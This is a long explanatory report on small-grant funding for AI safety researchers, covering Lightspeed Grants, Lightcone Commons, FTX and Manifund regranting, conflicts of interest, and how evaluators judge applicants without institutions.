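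### The 2023 Lightspeed round

Lightspeed Grants was Habryka's earlier attempt to make the S-Process quick and easy for applicants. After more than five years of grantmaking, he thought existing funders asked for needlessly complicated applications and left people waiting for months. The delays hurt small experiments most, because a researcher might wait two months for money to try an idea, spend a month on the trial, and then wait another two months for money to continue. Habryka also wanted donors to see the applications and the evaluators' reasoning, at a time when the Long-Term Future Fund was publishing less of its own.

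The round opened in June 2023 with a planned budget of $5 million. Lightcone invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million and gave applicants 30 days to complete its short form. It aimed to answer everyone within 60 days. Applicants who could explain why they needed money sooner could opt into venture grants and hear back within 14 days. "Venture grants" was Lightspeed's name for speculation grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's existing grantors made from their own budgets. Habryka hoped eventually to answer most applicants within two weeks.

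Individuals could apply without a charity's backing, and Lightcone arranged for Hack Club Bank to act as fiscal sponsor where necessary. Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and their networks, including whether they knew applicants and referees. Such contacts make an application much quicker to check, but they also favour people the evaluators' circle already knows, the same problem Rebecca Kagan described at the Long-Term Future Fund.

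The round received about 600 requests. The default requests totaled around $150 million, and the maximum requests totaled $350 million. The average default request was so about $250,000, far more than most independent researchers need for a few months' work. Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the funding bar he had used at other funds, and guessed that with more time he would have found another $5 million to $10 million. At the time, he expected the round to distribute $5 million to $10 million.

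It ended near the top of that range, with $9.62 million in recommended grants. If each of the 95 grants was for a separate request, about one request in six succeeded, similar to the Long-Term Future Fund's 19% over much the same period. The total was roughly half to two thirds of the amount Habryka had thought worth funding. But that amount was one evaluator's opinion, and the other evaluators may have spent much of the money on projects he would have ranked lower.

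Lightspeed paid out in two tranches. The first-tranche grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list add up to about $5.67 million for 68 recipients, slightly above the planned budget. The second tranche, of about $3.95 million, increased many of those grants and funded 27 new recipients. Habryka later confirmed that extra money had allowed Lightcone to reverse some rejections, so applicants could be turned down simply because the money had run out, as at the Long-Term Future Fund.

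Grants listed under a person's surname varied widely in size. Hiremath Interpretability Tools got $1,000 and Krachun AI Safety Research $9,900, while Payor Alignment Research got $266,000 and Hebbar Cognition Theory $269,200. Some of these grants may have supported more than one person. Lightspeed also gave a small part of its money, $197,659, to the Long-Term Future Fund, another group of small-grant evaluators.

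No public review of what the Lightspeed grantees achieved appears to exist. For 68 of the 95 grants, worth about $4.7 million or nearly half the total, the list has a placeholder instead of a purpose, with details promised in a later Lightspeed announcement. An outsider can look up the larger organisations, but for many of the individuals would have only a surname and a few words from which to work out what they had promised to do. The round shows that Lightcone could evaluate hundreds of applications and distribute millions of dollars in a few months, but it provides almost no evidence about how often such grants led to lasting work.

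### Why Lightspeed did not run again

The evaluators cost $100,000 ($20,000 each), or about $170 per application. Lightcone's staff also spent around eight months of working time on the round. Much of this was Habryka's time. He took no salary, but valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation. He later said further rounds would be unsustainable without roughly $500,000 a year for operations, about 5% of what the first round gave away.

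Lightcone struggled to raise that money. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had refused to fund anything except Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. Donors who were willing to pay for grants were less interested in paying for the work of choosing them. The bankrupt FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it a difficult time to distribute millions of dollars.

JJ Hepburn, who co-founded the nonprofit AI Safety Support, wanted another round but had some criticisms of the first. He thought the name was a mistake because it raised expectations of speed, which other funders were failing to deliver. He also found the S-Process an odd choice for a fast program. To his knowledge, nobody had ever run it quickly, and one small problem can delay the whole round because the calculation needs every input. Decisions took longer than he expected, but he still considered the round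 quick overall. He thought its communication was much better than the Long-Term Future Fund's because applicants had a clear date for an answer, and uncertainty harmed them more than the wait.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-Process. He said that speculation grants were part of the system and that he knew of no faster way to make grants. According to him, everyone who asked for a speculation grant got an answer within two weeks, and the main decisions came at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

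Both accounts can be accurate, because applicants who found a willing grantor got money quickly while the others had to wait for the full calculation. Hepburn's objection still applies to the second group, despite Habryka's reply. A program could shorten their wait by holding more rounds or giving grantors larger budgets, and Lightcone Commons plans to do both.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone opened the new platform to applications in July 2026 and set 22 August as the deadline for the first round. It promised recommendations by about 22 October and payment within a month after that. It plans to hold further rounds every three months, and late applications move automatically to the next one.

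Habryka had told Chen that about $10 million would be a good size for the first round, but by the launch he expected $15 million to $25 million. The provisional funders included Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund with about $2 million each. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Lightspeed had advertised its benefits to applicants, but he now wanted above all to persuade donors, who can inspect the applications and most evaluations, simulate their grants, and leave at any time before the round ends.

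In the last step, which is binding, the funders approve their final grants. If one funder changes a budget or ranking, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all of them have approved. They then have two months to send the money. Lightcone bars any funder who fails to pay from future rounds and tries to find another funder for the affected projects. No funder can veto another's grant, so funders who disagree strongly can still jointly fund projects they all support.

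The new rules remove several barriers for independent researchers. Individuals don't need to find a sponsor, because Lightcone Commons decides whether their work counts as charitable and sponsors it if it does. Some funders can also pay for work that doesn't qualify. Applicants from outside the United States are eligible, though Lightcone warns that it probably can't get money to people in Russia or India. Applicants can keep editing their proposals after submitting them. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the website grantmaking.ai, so those applicants don't have to start again.

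An application no longer needs a speculation grant to enter the round on equal terms. A screening team reads and labels every application, but evaluators may ignore those outside the subjects they know. This lets specialists spend their time on proposals they can judge, though an unusual proposal might get no full evaluation if no evaluator is interested in its subject. Evaluators can use AI tools and don't have to follow a set rubric.

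Lightcone charges a 3% platform fee, and evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, with discounts on both for the largest donors. At full rates, a $20 million round would bring in $600,000 for Lightcone and $400,000 for evaluators. Lightcone's share would exceed the $500,000 a year that Habryka once needed to continue Lightspeed, although quarterly rounds and new software presumably cost more to run. The fees at least tie Lightcone's income to the grants, so it no longer has to find a separate donor for its overheads.

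They also change evaluators' pay. Lightspeed paid each evaluator a flat $20,000. On the new platform, an evaluator earns that much by directing $1 million, whether the money goes to two organisations or a hundred individuals, even though checking a hundred people takes far longer. Lightcone estimates that evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, plus 20 to 30 hours each round, and an evaluator who stays near that minimum can't look closely at many small applications. Evaluators may care about finding good small grants regardless of the pay, but the fee doesn't reward the extra work.

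Speculation grants, which the platform calls direct grants, could therefore matter more to independent researchers than the quarterly round does. Lightcone limited them in the first round, but in later rounds it aims for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. Funders can review each of these grants themselves, have Lightcone's staff run through a short checklist, or let the grantor act without review.

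Smaller funders with narrow interests have also started using the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* is an application page for a themed fund sponsored by the organisation Ought, and applications made there also enter the general round. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes a plan to make very small grants through the platform for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms runs a specialist fund and had chosen its prizewinners alone. A shared platform gives such a fund applications, payment services and other evaluators' opinions, which it could hardly arrange on its own.

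By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had published a report on the first round. The report's totals, not July's forecast, are the right measure of the round's size.

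## Delegating budgets to individuals: Manifund regranting

Each Manifund regrantor has a budget and can fund a project without first persuading colleagues, so the program depends mainly on choosing good regrantors. Unlike the grantors at Lightcone Commons, they are not held accountable in a later round.

### The FTX precedent

Manifund took the idea from the FTX Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, which tried regranting in 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* introduced a first group of 21 regrantors, whose budgets would typically run from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expire after six months. The fund wanted regrantors who would find projects its own staff would miss, and it leaned towards people without easy access to money.

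By April it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether it later supported the same projects itself.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 168 regrants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. The 110 for less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million, while the 11 largest totaled $23 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

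The staff were still more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call that attracted over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, though this comparison leaves out the regrantors' own hours. The staff thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the regranted projects. They said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. If both judgments are right, regrantors added more by finding projects than by judging them differently from the staff. For example, one regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, contacted the student and recommended a grant for full-time work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

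Beckstead and colleagues planned to review the trial more systematically after it ended in the autumn. FTX went bankrupt in November, and that review does not seem to have appeared. Open Philanthropy later provided $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees affected by the collapse.

### From recommendation to payment

Manifund's program opened in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and some smaller grants. It had 14 regrantors, with budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Donors can choose which regrantors get their money or leave the choice to Manifund, but they cannot veto individual grants afterwards. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its costs.

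Most regrants start with a conversation between the regrantor and somebody who needs money. Applicants can also post a proposal on the site and hope a regrantor funds it, but in 2023 regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. The regrantor sets the amount and writes an explanation. If the project has no proposal yet, the regrantor can write one for the recipient.

The recipient then signs an agreement. Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the platform, requires grantees to use the money only for charitable purposes and bars them from campaigning for political candidates, according to its *Process for selecting grantees*. Nearly all grantees also agree not to lobby. Staff check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. They can refuse any grant, though Manifund expects to defer to its regrantors most of the time. Once staff approve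 the grant, the recipient can withdraw the money from their account on the site.

In 2023, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, it said it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the recommendation in urgent cases. The Long-Term Future Fund had typically taken about a month just to answer applications.

Manifund's site shows the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. This lets outsiders follow what became of a grantee, which was impossible with the Long-Term Future Fund's anonymous grants. Manifund sends projects that need confidentiality to other funders. One commenter on the launch post pointed out that applying is riskier for people with unusual names, because anyone who searches for them will find the proposal.

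On its data page, Manifund also gives reasons for only some contributions. It quotes regrantors on most of the larger contributions to its biggest projects, but gives no reasons for Lauren Mangla's $30,000 towards research on how AI systems might bargain with agents they never interact with.

### Why leave the decision to one person

A regrantor may already know things that a committee would need days to find out. In 2023 Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, gave about $10,500 for introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that some researchers use to study how neural networks learn. Gleave had mentored the recipient, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, and still worked with him. Gleave knew that Farrugia-Roberts had covered the subject in a master's thesis, collected the relevant papers and taught extensively.

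Regrantors can also offer money to people who haven't asked for it. Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker granted him $7,200, which paid for five weeks of research during which Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A fund that waits for applications would probably never have considered funding him.

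Speed matters most when a project is already under way. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was mentoring several projects in the MATS training program when they ran short of computing power. He wrote to the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 a couple of days later. Two months later, having seen some progress, Aschenbrenner added another $200,000.

Manifund also argues that making individuals publicly responsible for grants encourages more speculative bets. When a committee averages its scores, no one person answers for a bad grant or gets credit for a good one, whereas a regrantor does. Public responsibility also lets donors give more money to regrantors who choose well. But it takes years to tell whether research has succeeded, so decisions about next year's budgets have to rest largely on how promising the grants look.

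A commenter who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed. He preferred averaging votes and said he had made his best grants as part of a team. Austin Chen replied that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but that for grants under about $20,000 he would rather move faster. Even so, individual regrantors have continued to make grants of $200,000 or more alone.

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants would be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because anyone well connected knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This supports adding regrantors more than giving each one a larger budget, since someone who has already funded the few people they know best loses much of that advantage when looking for the next grant.

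### Busy regrantors

The best-qualified regrantors tend to have demanding jobs. In 2023, Manifund's main donor chose five well-known people, each with up to about $400,000 to give. Together they initiated five grants. Manifund itself chose another 11 regrantors and gave them about $50,000 each. They initiated 11 grants with less than a third as much money. In its review of the year, Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to justify much time from people in such demand. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was an exception. He made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget.

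Much of the large regrantors' money remained unspent until the last weeks of the year. Three of them then rushed in recommendations that together exceeded the budget, so Manifund had to refuse two grants it would normally have approved. It apologised to the applicants for possibly raising false hopes. It also doubted that the best opportunities had happened to appear just before the deadline. At a midpoint review in September, the donor had judged the grants somewhat better than expected.

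Manifund now wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, though its list of people to recruit for 2026 still includes busy people whose jobs bring them into contact with good projects. Unlike the FTX fund, Manifund did not pay its regrantors at first. Chen worried that paying them per grant or per dollar would create bad incentives, and in 2023 he postponed a decision on pay.

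### Conflicts of interest

A regrantor who knows an applicant well enough to decide quickly may also be the applicant's friend, mentor or colleague. Manifund sometimes lets regrantors fund projects they advise or take part in, after a stricter check, but generally doesn't let them fund their own salaries. In an undated and apparently earlier version of the rules, Manifund promised more scrutiny but did not include the limit on salaries.

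Some regrantors have gone further than the rules require. Becker referred a $41,700 biosecurity project to another regrantor and put in no money himself because he had a conflict of interest with the recipient. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, paid for only part of an impact analysis to reduce his own conflict of interest. He also published a list of his interests, including his hope of staying a regrantor, which he thought probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. In the same statement on Manifund, he asked the researcher to put the key results in a public database, where others could spot discrepancies.

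Other conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. In 2023 Tristan Hume, a regrantor who worked at Anthropic, directed $150,000 to MATS, which trains researchers whom Anthropic and its competitors hire. Manifund remarked that its two Anthropic regrantors seemed willing to pay for the talent that MATS brought to their company and field. In May 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers, gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", apparently run by researchers he supervised. A mentor may know better than anyone whether a project needs money, but also benefits when it succeeds. The published rules cover a regrantor's own projects and pay but don't specifically address employers or mentees.

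The first public complaint, in a comment on the launch post, was about Manifund's founders. The commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, the site's engineer, who is married to Chen, had a $50,000 budget but no record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that he and Weinberg had budgets so that they would use their own product, and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her. The commenter found this more acceptable but still a little odd.

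### Where the money went

Manifund's data page lists every regrant since April 2025. The totals below for earlier periods are approximate because they come from Manifund's 2023 review and from subtraction.

| Period | Regrants | Total | Mean regrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | About $1.9 million | – |
| January 2024–March 2025 | – | About $1.2 million | – |
| Both periods together | 185 | About $3.1 million | About $17,000 |
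| April 2025–June 2026 | 146 | $2.0 million | About $13,600 |
| All | 331 | $5.1 million | About $15,400 |

The appeal for 2026 gives the program's total budget to date as $5.2 million, so regrantors had spent nearly all of it. Manifund had announced the 2025 program with $2.25 million and its first ten regrantors. Three of the ten, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, have no grants on the list. They may have withdrawn or never used their budgets. Others joined, and 14 people eventually made grants, two of whom gave only $100 each.

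The median regrant in this period was about $6,500. The mean was twice as high because ten regrants of $50,000 or more accounted for 43% of the money. Kidd and Chen made 68 of the 146 regrants with about 15% of the money, so the supply of very small grants depended heavily on them. Nanda directed about $450,000, close to a quarter of the total.

Manifund does not record whether a recipient is an individual or an organisation, so the share of money that reached individuals can only be estimated as a range. Grants whose titles plainly refer to one person's work, career or travel make up about 6% of the money. Another 56% went to the eight largest projects, all of which were organisations, teams or group programs. Individuals therefore received between about 6% and 44%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because many of the remaining grants went to research projects whose titles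 don't show how many people were involved.

Regrantors can also end up giving organisations money they had meant for individuals. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. In December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He said this was not the kind of grant he had planned to make, but he thought Lightcone's event venue deserved support.

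### Manifund's review of its own regrants

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson examined six regrants in 2025, three favourites and three that seemed a poor fit for the program. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described these judgments as low-confidence. The post also asked readers to fund the 2025 program, so the choice of favourites served as advertising too.

The test was whether a regrant had funded something that other funders would have missed or funded too slowly. A grant could fail this test and still be a good use of money. Chen added that he wanted regrants to resemble early investments in undervalued people, and that the three poor fits looked more like extra money for groups everybody already knew were good.

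One favourite was the first research funding for Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. Another was $37,000 from Becker and Hubinger for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that two people had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker had argued that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers could be nervous for similar reasons. After the first grant, ChinaTalk grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, expanded its team to six, and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media. The growth can't all be credited to the regrant, because ChinaTalk was already doing impressive work and received other money during that time.

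The third favourite was a 2024 overview of technical AI safety research by Gavin Leech and colleagues. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000, and Nanda and Kidd quickly provided $9,000, enough for the basic version. A Manifund post about the project then led Open Philanthropy to add $5,000, and Richardson also counts $12,000 from other donors. The overview appeared that December and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition. The larger budget would have covered a polished report for policymakers, but Leech's team never made it because Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. The leftover money went towards the next edition. Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been especially good.

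By 2026, Manifund was overstating Open Philanthropy's contribution. In a post inviting wealthy donors to join, it wrote that its publicity had led the foundation to fund the rest of the project. Richardson's account shows that the foundation paid for a small part and turned down the most ambitious piece.

Each of the three poor fits came from a single regrantor, and none was for less than $100,000:

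| Recipient | Regrantor and amount | Richardson's concern | The regrantor's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a pilot of a new AI benchmark | Leopold Aschenbrenner, $200,000 | Confidential plans, an already well-funded organisation, and a risk of speeding up AI progress | Epoch had no other funding for this project, and better benchmarks help inform policy |
| Center for AI Safety, for the publication AI Frontiers | Dan Hendrycks, $250,000 | Hendrycks directs the Center and edits the publication | AI Frontiers was too new to judge |
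| SaferAI, for general support | Adam Gleave, $100,000 | Inexperienced leaders and fast growth, with several funders already | Few groups had made progress on AI policy in the European Union, and SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money |

The grant to the Center for AI Safety shows a weakness in the case for delegation. Richardson reasoned that donors who admire Hendrycks's own projects can give to the Center directly, so those who give him a regranting budget presumably want him to find other people's work. Hendrycks objected to the choice of example and suggested his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, which tests whether AI models have knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. He said that grant had similar features but more time had passed. He had a point, since a year later Manifund listed the $190,000 benchmark grant among its greatest successes,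 though that success doesn't show that the project needed a regrantor to fund it.

Gleave's defence of SaferAI is stronger when judged by Manifund's own criteria. If the largest funder in the field can't support an organisation, a regrant may well provide money that nobody else would. Richardson worried that SaferAI also lacked management experience, in which case more money would help it less than it would help a group that lacked only funding.

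Chen drew four warning signs from the poor fits: a regrant of $100,000 or more, a recipient that already has plenty of money, a decision made by a single regrantor, and a regrantor who is extremely busy. But he argued against treating them as rules. A single large grant is sometimes right, an established group may use extra money better than a new one, and busy people are often busy because they are good at what they do. Famous regrantors also make fundraising easier, though this benefits Manifund more than grantees. Most regrants involve only one regrantor. Chen recalled that each regrantor had held back from funding some obviously good organisations, hoping that another would fund them instead.

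Large regrants continued after the review, and four of at least $100,000 account for about a quarter of the money in the 2025 cycle. Only some fit Chen's pattern. Becker's regrant went to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and five regrantors jointly supported the research organisation Forethought.

For its 2026 appeal, Manifund asked Anthropic's AI system Claude to rank all of Manifund's past regrants with hindsight, then presented six of the top eight as its biggest successes. The list doesn't include a count of projects that achieved little, so it can't show how often regrants work.

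### Regrantors who use their own money

In 2026, Manifund began asking some regrantors to fund part of their own budgets. Many of its best regrantors worked at AI companies, and some had recently become able to sell their shares. With $2 million from donors, Manifund planned to support 10 to 15 regrantors. With $5 million, it hoped to give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

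People with at least $50,000 to give can also join as fully self-funded regrantors. Manifund mainly helps them with administration. Wealthy donors often keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay out only to registered charities, so an independent researcher would need a fiscal sponsor to receive it. Manifund can act as the sponsor, and it also arranges the agreement and the bank transfer. Self-funded regrantors can also make loans and investments, with repayments returning to their accounts for future grants. One of them, Jueyan Zhang, lent $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch.

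Regrantors who fund their own budgets have a stronger reason to choose carefully, but no outside donor can move the money to someone else after a year of poor grants. Self-funding also gives employees of AI companies more influence over which independent safety research gets funded, including research on their employers' products.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at an AI company, tested a very simple version of regranting. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, Gao asked Chen for help with the logistics and launched the program the same day. Every grant is for $10,000, so neither side has to negotiate a budget, and people can apply at any time. Gao wants unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and has little interest in incremental academic papers or the language of grant applications. By early July, Gao had made ten grants, mostly for technical safety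 work.

Three Manifund regrantors, Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, also became the initial reviewers for a $1 million round at grantmaking.ai, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. An applicant they reject at one program may therefore face the same reviewers at another.

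## Judging an application from a researcher without an institution

A committee, a pooled ranking or a single regrantor may allocate the money, but someone still has to judge whether the applicant is likely to do good research. A university can study a candidate's publications and letters from supervisors, and colleagues will notice within months if it chose badly. An independent researcher may have no supervisor and no papers, so evaluators need other evidence, which they mostly use to judge the person. Zhang wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that when fund managers seriously considered a project and then rejected it, they usually doubted the applicant's ability or fit for the work. Applicants often assumed that the fund disliked their topic.

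### Signs of promise

The best substitute for a publication list is earlier work that anyone can inspect. John Wentworth had no institution but had written a lot of research that influenced leading people in the field. When he asked for $35,000 in 2021, four of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers gave the request the highest possible score.

Most applicants have less to show. Oliver Habryka described a harder decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report (2019). Alexander Turner, a PhD student whose university paid him to teach, asked for $30,000 so he could spend more time on AI safety. He had worked through mathematics textbooks in public on LessWrong, asked for criticism early, and soon devised a new way to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired this approach to learning, but thought research on side effects "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress"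 on the central problems. Researchers he trusted disagreed, and he said that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not as much money.

A reference is more useful when the referee will also spend time advising the applicant. In 2021 Adam Gleave recommended $60,000 for a year of independent research by Adam Shimi, who had a PhD in another area of computer science. Gleave set a fairly high bar for such requests because "it is hard to be a productive researcher in isolation". Evan Hubinger, an established safety researcher, was already advising Shimi for about an hour a week, which reassured Gleave that somebody would notice if the work went wrong. Shimi's earlier papers had few citations, and Gleave didn't know that area well enough to judge them, so he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

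Conversations are harder for outsiders to assess. In the 2019 round Alex Zhu, then a manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave nearly the same reasons each time. Zhu liked their research directions and had learned a good deal about AI safety from talking with each of them. Zhu had also co-founded a company with one of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety nonprofit, were to assess the quality of the work later. A good conversation is weak evidence that somebody can finish a research project alone, though Zhu may have been right about all three.

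A call with an applicant is more useful when the evaluator knows beforehand what they need to find out. Asya Bergal considered an $18,000 grant for Toby Bonvoisin to begin a doctorate on how viruses spread in hospitals. She didn't think the topic would do much to prevent the worst pandemics, so the grant made sense only if Bonvoisin later moved to more important work. She had never met him. She asked about his motives and plans, and his answers persuaded her that he probably would make that move.

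Evaluators could also set a test task, as many employers do. None of these recommendations relied on one, perhaps because somebody would have to design and mark a new task for almost every topic.

The size of a grant also affects how much grantmakers check. Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety. He had heard good things about Lummis but hadn't checked them, which he accepted because the grant was the round's smallest and seemed unlikely to do harm. He recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin after reading only a little of her research on AI forecasting. His main reason was that a capable person who had just left a job needed time to find the right place, and he planned to read much more if she applied again. The fund gave McCaslin another $80,401 in 2021.

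AI tools have made some of these signs less reliable. *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* recommends using software to detect AI-written text and quickly checking that the applicant exists. The writer, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and for ACX Grants (a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander), also gives less credit than before for working code or a valid proof, because producing one no longer takes rare skill. Good work done with AI still suggests good judgment, but that judgment is harder to verify.

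The same evaluator suggests assuming, as a shortcut, that almost every qualified applicant for a research grant will have a PhD and a research job, or be a student working towards them. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many of the people small-grant programs exist to find. The evaluator also wants to give outsiders their first funding, and says this is much easier when they can show results. A finished piece of work may therefore decide whether anyone reads the rest of an application from somebody without credentials.

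### Backing a person or a plan

Funders ask for little argument about how a project will reduce the risk from AI. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, expects most applicants for its rapid project grants to finish the form in under 15 minutes. According to its *Safety Research Grants* page, Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and CVs. Leo Gao lets applicants interpret his program's purpose broadly if they can justify how their idea contributes. The ARM Fund prefers a concrete account of how a project will reduce risk, but it will support a project with a vaguer case if the project looks good enough otherwise.

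One reason for asking so little is that research plans change, since a newcomer's first idea is often wrong and a capable person will drop it and find a better one. McCaslin's 2019 application listed possible topics and described how she would choose among them. She would generate ideas, spend several hours testing each, and pursue those that seemed most important, tractable and neglected. An evaluator who insisted on a fixed plan would have pushed her to commit before she had tested her ideas.

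Joel Becker planned to back "people not projects" as a Manifund regrantor, relying on an unusually large professional network. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* (Becker, 2023) reports that the network helped little. Of eight grants, only one came from asking the network for suggestions, and only one depended on Becker's existing private knowledge. Becker still hoped the approach could work with more face-to-face conversations and a budget above $50,000. But a regrantor who doesn't know the applicants well has only thin applications to judge.

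There is also a serious case against being relaxed about plans, since a vague plan may hide the lack of one. Zhang described an application that used fashionable terms and had several endorsements from people in the community. After reading it closely and discussing it, the managers still couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable. Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), advises particular caution about projects that amount to giving power to a questionable person and hoping for the best.

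Even a talented person may never work on the problem the funder cares about. In 2021 Gleave recommended a $41,869 grant for an anonymous PhD student at Oxford who had a strong publication record but had done no work directly aimed at AI safety. He estimated about a 25% chance that the student would not have changed direction after three years, and said he would regret the grant in that case.

A short, revisable statement of aims would answer much of this objection. Half a page could give the question, the first experiment, why the answer matters, and what result would make the applicant change course. An evaluator could show it to a specialist, who can say more about a definite experiment than about a general interest. The statement would also show whether the applicant knows the earlier work. In the 2023 question session, Zhang said it was worrying when applicants didn't, but was happy to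 fund work in a crowded area if they could explain why it needed more effort. If the applicant later asked for more money, the evaluator could use the statement to tell a reasoned change of direction from drift.

Funders shouldn't hold grantees to the half-page research statement in their application, or researchers will keep doing experiments they no longer believe in. AI can also write a convincing statement, so the evaluator should ask the applicant to defend it in conversation.

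### Putting a number on it

Fund managers seldom calculate what a grant is worth. In 2023, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had estimated the value of whole classes of grants, such as stipends for independent researchers, and used rules of thumb for individual cases. A third compared applications with a grant that was barely worth making. If an applicant requested three times as much money, the manager asked whether the grant would do more good than three barely worthwhile ones.

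Gleave published a fuller estimate when recommending the Oxford student. He assumed that an extra $20,000 a year, spent on things like a cleaner and office equipment, would free two to eight hours a week for research. Over a 50-week year, that is 100 to 400 hours, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, lean towards paying $100, and lean against paying $200. For a particular person, he might multiply or divide these figures by four.

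His estimate therefore ranged from excellent to poor value for money, before he adjusted for the student's ability. It couldn't settle the decision, but it showed that he needed to find out how many hours the money would free and how good the student was compared with other researchers.

Grantmakers disagree about whether numerical estimates help them judge applications. Stein-Perlman's team quantifies nearly everything and gives the estimates substantial weight, especially when comparing projects as different as lobbying and laboratory research. But he thinks most people's estimates are much worse than their intuition and that they are right not to copy his team. *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* considers how much success would matter, how likely it is, and whether the donation would make the difference, but sees little value in scoring the answers. For a small research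 stipend, the estimate usually depends most on the applicant's ability, which evaluators have to judge anyway.

### Applicants whom other funders have refused

Adverse selection occurs when better-informed funders take the strongest applicants and leave the rest to funders who know less. Suppose 100 people apply to a well-informed fund, and 40 of them would do good work. The fund accepts 30 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60. Of the 64 it rejects, 10 (16%) would do good work.

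Suppose a second fund accepts 70% of good applicants and 30% of the others. If it saw all 100 applicants, 61% of its grants would go to good ones. If it saw only the 64 rejected applicants, that share would fall to 30%, even though its managers would be judging equally well.

The effect is weaker when the first fund rejects people for other reasons. If it could afford to fund only half the applicants it liked, 30% of those it turned away would be good. Funders often run short of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2023. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander told his 656 applicants that he sometimes rejected a project because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate it.

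Gleave worried about adverse selection among PhD students, because universities and governments already fund most of the strong ones. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 from the fund. Elders was ineligible for most other funding in Britain, so his lack of another funder was weak evidence about his ability.

Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) describes rejected applications, with details altered or combined to protect the people involved. In one, an academic described the proposed research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. More often, a previous grant had led to mediocre work. In other cases, the grantmakers found credible evidence of misconduct,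 such as plagiarism or invented data. Other funders later supported many of these projects.

Some donors were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay for certain projects, so they paid for them first to save time. A colleague of Zhang's checked those grants and found that the fund had already rejected several of the projects. Zhang chose the examples partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm, so they don't show how common such problems are. Most rejected projects didn't seem worth the cost.

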